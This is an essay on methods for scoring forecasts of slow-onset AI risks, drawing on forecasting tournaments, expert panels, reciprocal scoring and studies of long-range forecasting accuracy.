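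A forecast can change the outcome it predicts even when nobody cheats. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles regularly, became a shared plan for the semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. A forecast that AI will decide all benefit claims by 2032 might work the same way if it persuaded ministries to stop recruiting officials.

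A warning can also look mistaken because it prevented the harm. To allow for this, a forecaster can publish two probabilities, such as a 40% chance of drift without new safeguards and a 10% chance with them. If the government then adopts the safeguards, only the 10% forecast can be scored, unless some regions go without them.

Comparing a forecast that assumes safeguards with one that assumes none might not show what the safeguards do. Governments may adopt them mainly where trouble has already started, so places with safeguards could end up worse off than places without them, even if the safeguards help. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this gap between conditional and causal forecasts and a way to study it. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved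 game, change one thing and see what follows.

### What the first three years of scores revealed

The best available scores for forecasts about long-term risk come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and subject experts tied overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that the tie hides large errors on particular subjects. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

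| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of trusting the experts. All four results probably have the same cause: language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as one piece of evidence, they are worth a ratio of between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65, which overstates the evidence that experts understand AI better if the results do share a cause. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting specialists likewise regard the whole run of misses since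 2022 as one big correlated failure.

Forecasts for green technology erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, but faster change occurred in only one.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. They did much better than members of the public, and taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. Simple methods do well on slow-moving quantities over short periods, so scores can be misleading for forecasts of slow-onset risk. Someone who predicts every year that citizens'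 influence will stay the same could have an excellent record until the decline begins, and a good one for some time afterwards if the decline is slow.

The scores also did not help to decide who is right about the long run. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the most accurate quarter of forecasters were about as worried as the rest. More questions will resolve in 2030.

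### What the expert panel has added

The institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who make new forecasts regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about a year after the panel's report.

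This result shows how a long deadline can hide a mistake about timing. A 60% forecast for 2040 gets a respectable squared-error penalty of 0.16. But according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of these problems that year, and that forecast gets a penalty of 0.90. Forecasters of slow harms should therefore attach probabilities to several dates, so that being wrong by ten years worsens their score.

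The panel has also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began in April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

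Panel members are revising their views of AI's likely effect on society by 2040, which they rated on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. This shift is larger than the one the two camps made during their adversarial collaboration, although it concerns how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm.

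One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) concerns something close to a slow-onset harm. The median expert on the panel gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two now. The question is easy to score because it will be resolved using an existing democracy index. But the index might miss a country that still holds elections when less and less depends on the results.

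Exact wording can cause similar problems over shorter periods. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

### Scoring a forecast against other forecasters

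Reciprocal scoring rewards people for forecasts that nobody can check yet. Organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters and pay the members of each for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to aim for accuracy, the best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded for matching reality, and both did better than a control group.

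The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that both groups may share an error. Suppose the organisers had used it for the Mathematical Olympiad question, and both groups had medians of 2.3%. A forecaster who privately believed the chance was 50% would have scored best by reporting 2.3%, because reporting 50% would have given a squared error of 0.23 against the other group's median, compared with zero for reporting 2.3%. Measured against the actual outcome, the 50% forecast would have been more accurate, with a squared error of 0.25 compared with 0.95.

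Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, can reward an error that both groups share. Short-range tests can't rule this out for slow harms, because two groups that understand next year's inflation well may still share a blind spot about institutions in 2055. Organisers can reduce the danger by choosing groups that disagree, such as worried experts and sceptics, and by also recording what each person privately believes. A large gap between private beliefs and reciprocal forecasts would show that people were conforming. Reciprocal scores are still useful for checking whether forecasters understand the other side and have worked hard on a question. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using such scores to judge explanations and how informative questions are, neither of which can be checked against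 an outcome.

### Do three good years predict thirty?

A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, though 300 days is still far short of thirty years.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test. In 1988 and 1997, researchers asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 they could score all the answers. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached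 further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

So forecasters' accuracy on a topic over short periods may give some guidance about their accuracy on it over longer ones. If people who study public administration can't beat generalists at predicting next year's planted-error results, there is little reason to trust their expertise about 2055. The evidence is thin, though, because Tetlock and colleagues had only two topics, small samples and rushed participants, and they say they were surprised to find anything worth publishing. Their topics, weapons acquisition and border changes, also had many precedents, whereas no country has yet stopped depending on human labour.

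Some mistakes show up without any wait. If the chance of an event is f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A forecaster who thinks drift has a 2% chance of starting in any given year should give it 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. People often give nearly the same figure for both periods, or add up the yearly probabilities. Checking forecasts for consistency can show that at least one is wrong, but it can't show that any of them are right.

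Long-range forecasts also need better records than short ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many old forecasts are too vague to score, and that agencies may stop measuring the quantity being forecast before the forecast falls due. A forecaster can name a backup measure at the start, and keep a copy of the data and the instructions for judging the outcome.

AI may eventually make it possible to test long-range forecasting without waiting for the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that AI systems were statistically level with professional forecasters on short-range questions in that summer's contest. Researchers could train a system only on text written before 1995 and score its forecasts for 2025, using thousands of questions instead of the few that people happened to write down. They would have to make sure that no later knowledge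 had leaked into the training text.

For slow-onset risks, scoring each link in a forecast is probably more useful than looking for a forecaster with a good general record. Suppose a forecaster predicts that, within three years, offices where officials miss most planted errors will take at least twice as long as other offices to clear the backlog after an AI outage. Forty offices would be enough for a first test. If those offices take no longer than the others, the forecaster should lower the likelihood ratio for missed errors in the national forecast, whatever the eventual national outcome.
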